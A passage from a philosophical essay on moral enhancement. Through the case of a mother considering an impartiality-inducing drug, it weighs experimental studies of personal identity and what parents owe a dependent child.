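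These judgements may help explain why people are wary of moral enhancement. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) asked young, healthy people which of their traits they would be willing to improve with a drug. They were most reluctant to improve traits that seemed fundamental to who they were. Douglas notes that, of the nineteen traits in the study, people least wanted to enhance empathy and kindness. But an advertisement promising to *enable* people to be who they are made such drugs more attractive than one promising to *enhance* them. Since the wording of an advertisement can change people's reluctance, that reluctance is a poor guide to whether a drug would threaten anybody's identity.

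Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom think that the experiments on Jim measure similarity rather than identity. "The same" can mean very similar, as when twins have the same face, or it can mean one and the same individual. If Jim loses his conscience, he becomes very unlike his old self, but he is still the same individual and still owes the money he borrowed. Lithuanian, unlike English, has separate phrases for the two meanings. When researchers used them to ask about memory loss, participants were more willing to say that the patient was still the same individual.

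Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, tried to answer this criticism by asking about duties. Each of their 290 participants thought of someone close to them and imagined that a mad scientist had swapped that person's brain with a stranger's. Later, only one of the two patients could live. Seven per cent of participants would have saved neither if the operation had left the patients' minds unchanged, compared with 5 per cent if both patients had lost their memories and 23 per cent if both had lost their consciences. Everett and colleagues think this suggests that participants were not judging similarity alone.

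But people might refuse to save a man without a conscience because he is dangerous or because they no longer like him, even if they are quite sure he is the same person. A second study by Everett and colleagues, in which participants decided whom to look after at home, also failed to reproduce the main result. Those participants thought the loved one's identity had survived equally well whether the patient had lost all memories, lost all conscience or had no mental change.

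So these experiments don't show that the mother would cease to exist if she took the treatment, since strangers' opinions can't determine whether somebody has survived. She would remember her whole life, live in the same body and keep most of her habits. Some philosophers, following Parfit, think that what matters is how closely a person's mind at one time is connected to her mind at another, which is a matter of degree. On that view, losing her devotion to her daughter would be a partial loss of herself, and coming to care a little more about other children would be a very small one, smaller than the changes people go through when they become parents.

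The experiments are better evidence about how other people would react. *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics* discusses a follow-up in which Strohminger and Nichols questioned relatives of people with diseases that damage the brain or nerves. The relatives were most likely to feel they had lost the person they knew when the disease had damaged moral character, and those relationships had also suffered most. Nobody in these studies had merely become more impartial, but the girl on the ward might well feel a similar loss if her mother stopped treating her as special. She would be right about how much had changed, even if her mother was plainly still the same individual.

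### What she would owe her daughter

The mother is still the same individual, so she keeps the obligations she had before. A man who borrows money and then takes a pill that makes him indifferent to his creditors still has to pay them back. Everett and colleagues use the term "special obligations" for what people owe to someone because of their relationship, rather than what they owe to everybody. Their example is what a grown child owes to a mother who has had a stroke, but parents have such obligations too. If these obligations depended on a parent's feelings, a father could escape them by losing interest in his children.

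It also matters that the girl has been relying on her mother. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that if you have led someone to expect something, and you know she will lose a good deal if it doesn't happen, you must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. Sometimes a warning is enough. If you can't give a colleague the lift you promised, you can tell her in time for her to catch the bus. But notice wouldn't help a nine-year-old find another mother, so the girl's mother would have to keep doing what her daughter depends on, such as coming to every appointment and being there at night, or find someone the girl trusts to do it.

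The treated mother could accept all of this without favouring anyone. Robert Goodin argued in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that people have special responsibilities towards those who are especially vulnerable to their choices. If the mother misses a visit to another family's child, his parents can comfort him, but if she misses a visit to her daughter, her daughter may have nobody else. Similarly, a doctor can care equally about all the sick people in a city and still owe her own patients their appointments.

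But the daughter may want more than reliable care. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who can save only one of several people in danger and chooses his wife. If he does so both because she is his wife and because morality permits saving one's wife, Williams says, he has had "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that the first thought would be enough. The daughter could feel the same way if her mother sits by her bed because vulnerable people have a claim on those they depend on.

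Matthew Liao goes further in *The Right to Be Loved* (2015), arguing that children have a right to be loved and not just looked after. Critics object that nobody can have a duty to feel something, since people can't love at will. Even if they are right, a mother who is considering the treatment can still decline to take something that would weaken the love she already has. If the treatment would do that, her daughter has a strong claim that she should refuse it. If it would only make her care more about other children, the claim is weaker, and her mother might meet it by promising beforehand to keep certain evenings for her daughter, whatever else she came to want.

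Stopping the treatment could also disappoint someone. Suppose the mother has spent three months visiting the boy in the next bed, and he now expects her every afternoon. When the effect wears off, she may not much want to go. He has relied on her too, although for a shorter time and for less, so she shouldn't just stop visiting. She could keep going until he goes home, or introduce him to somebody else who will.
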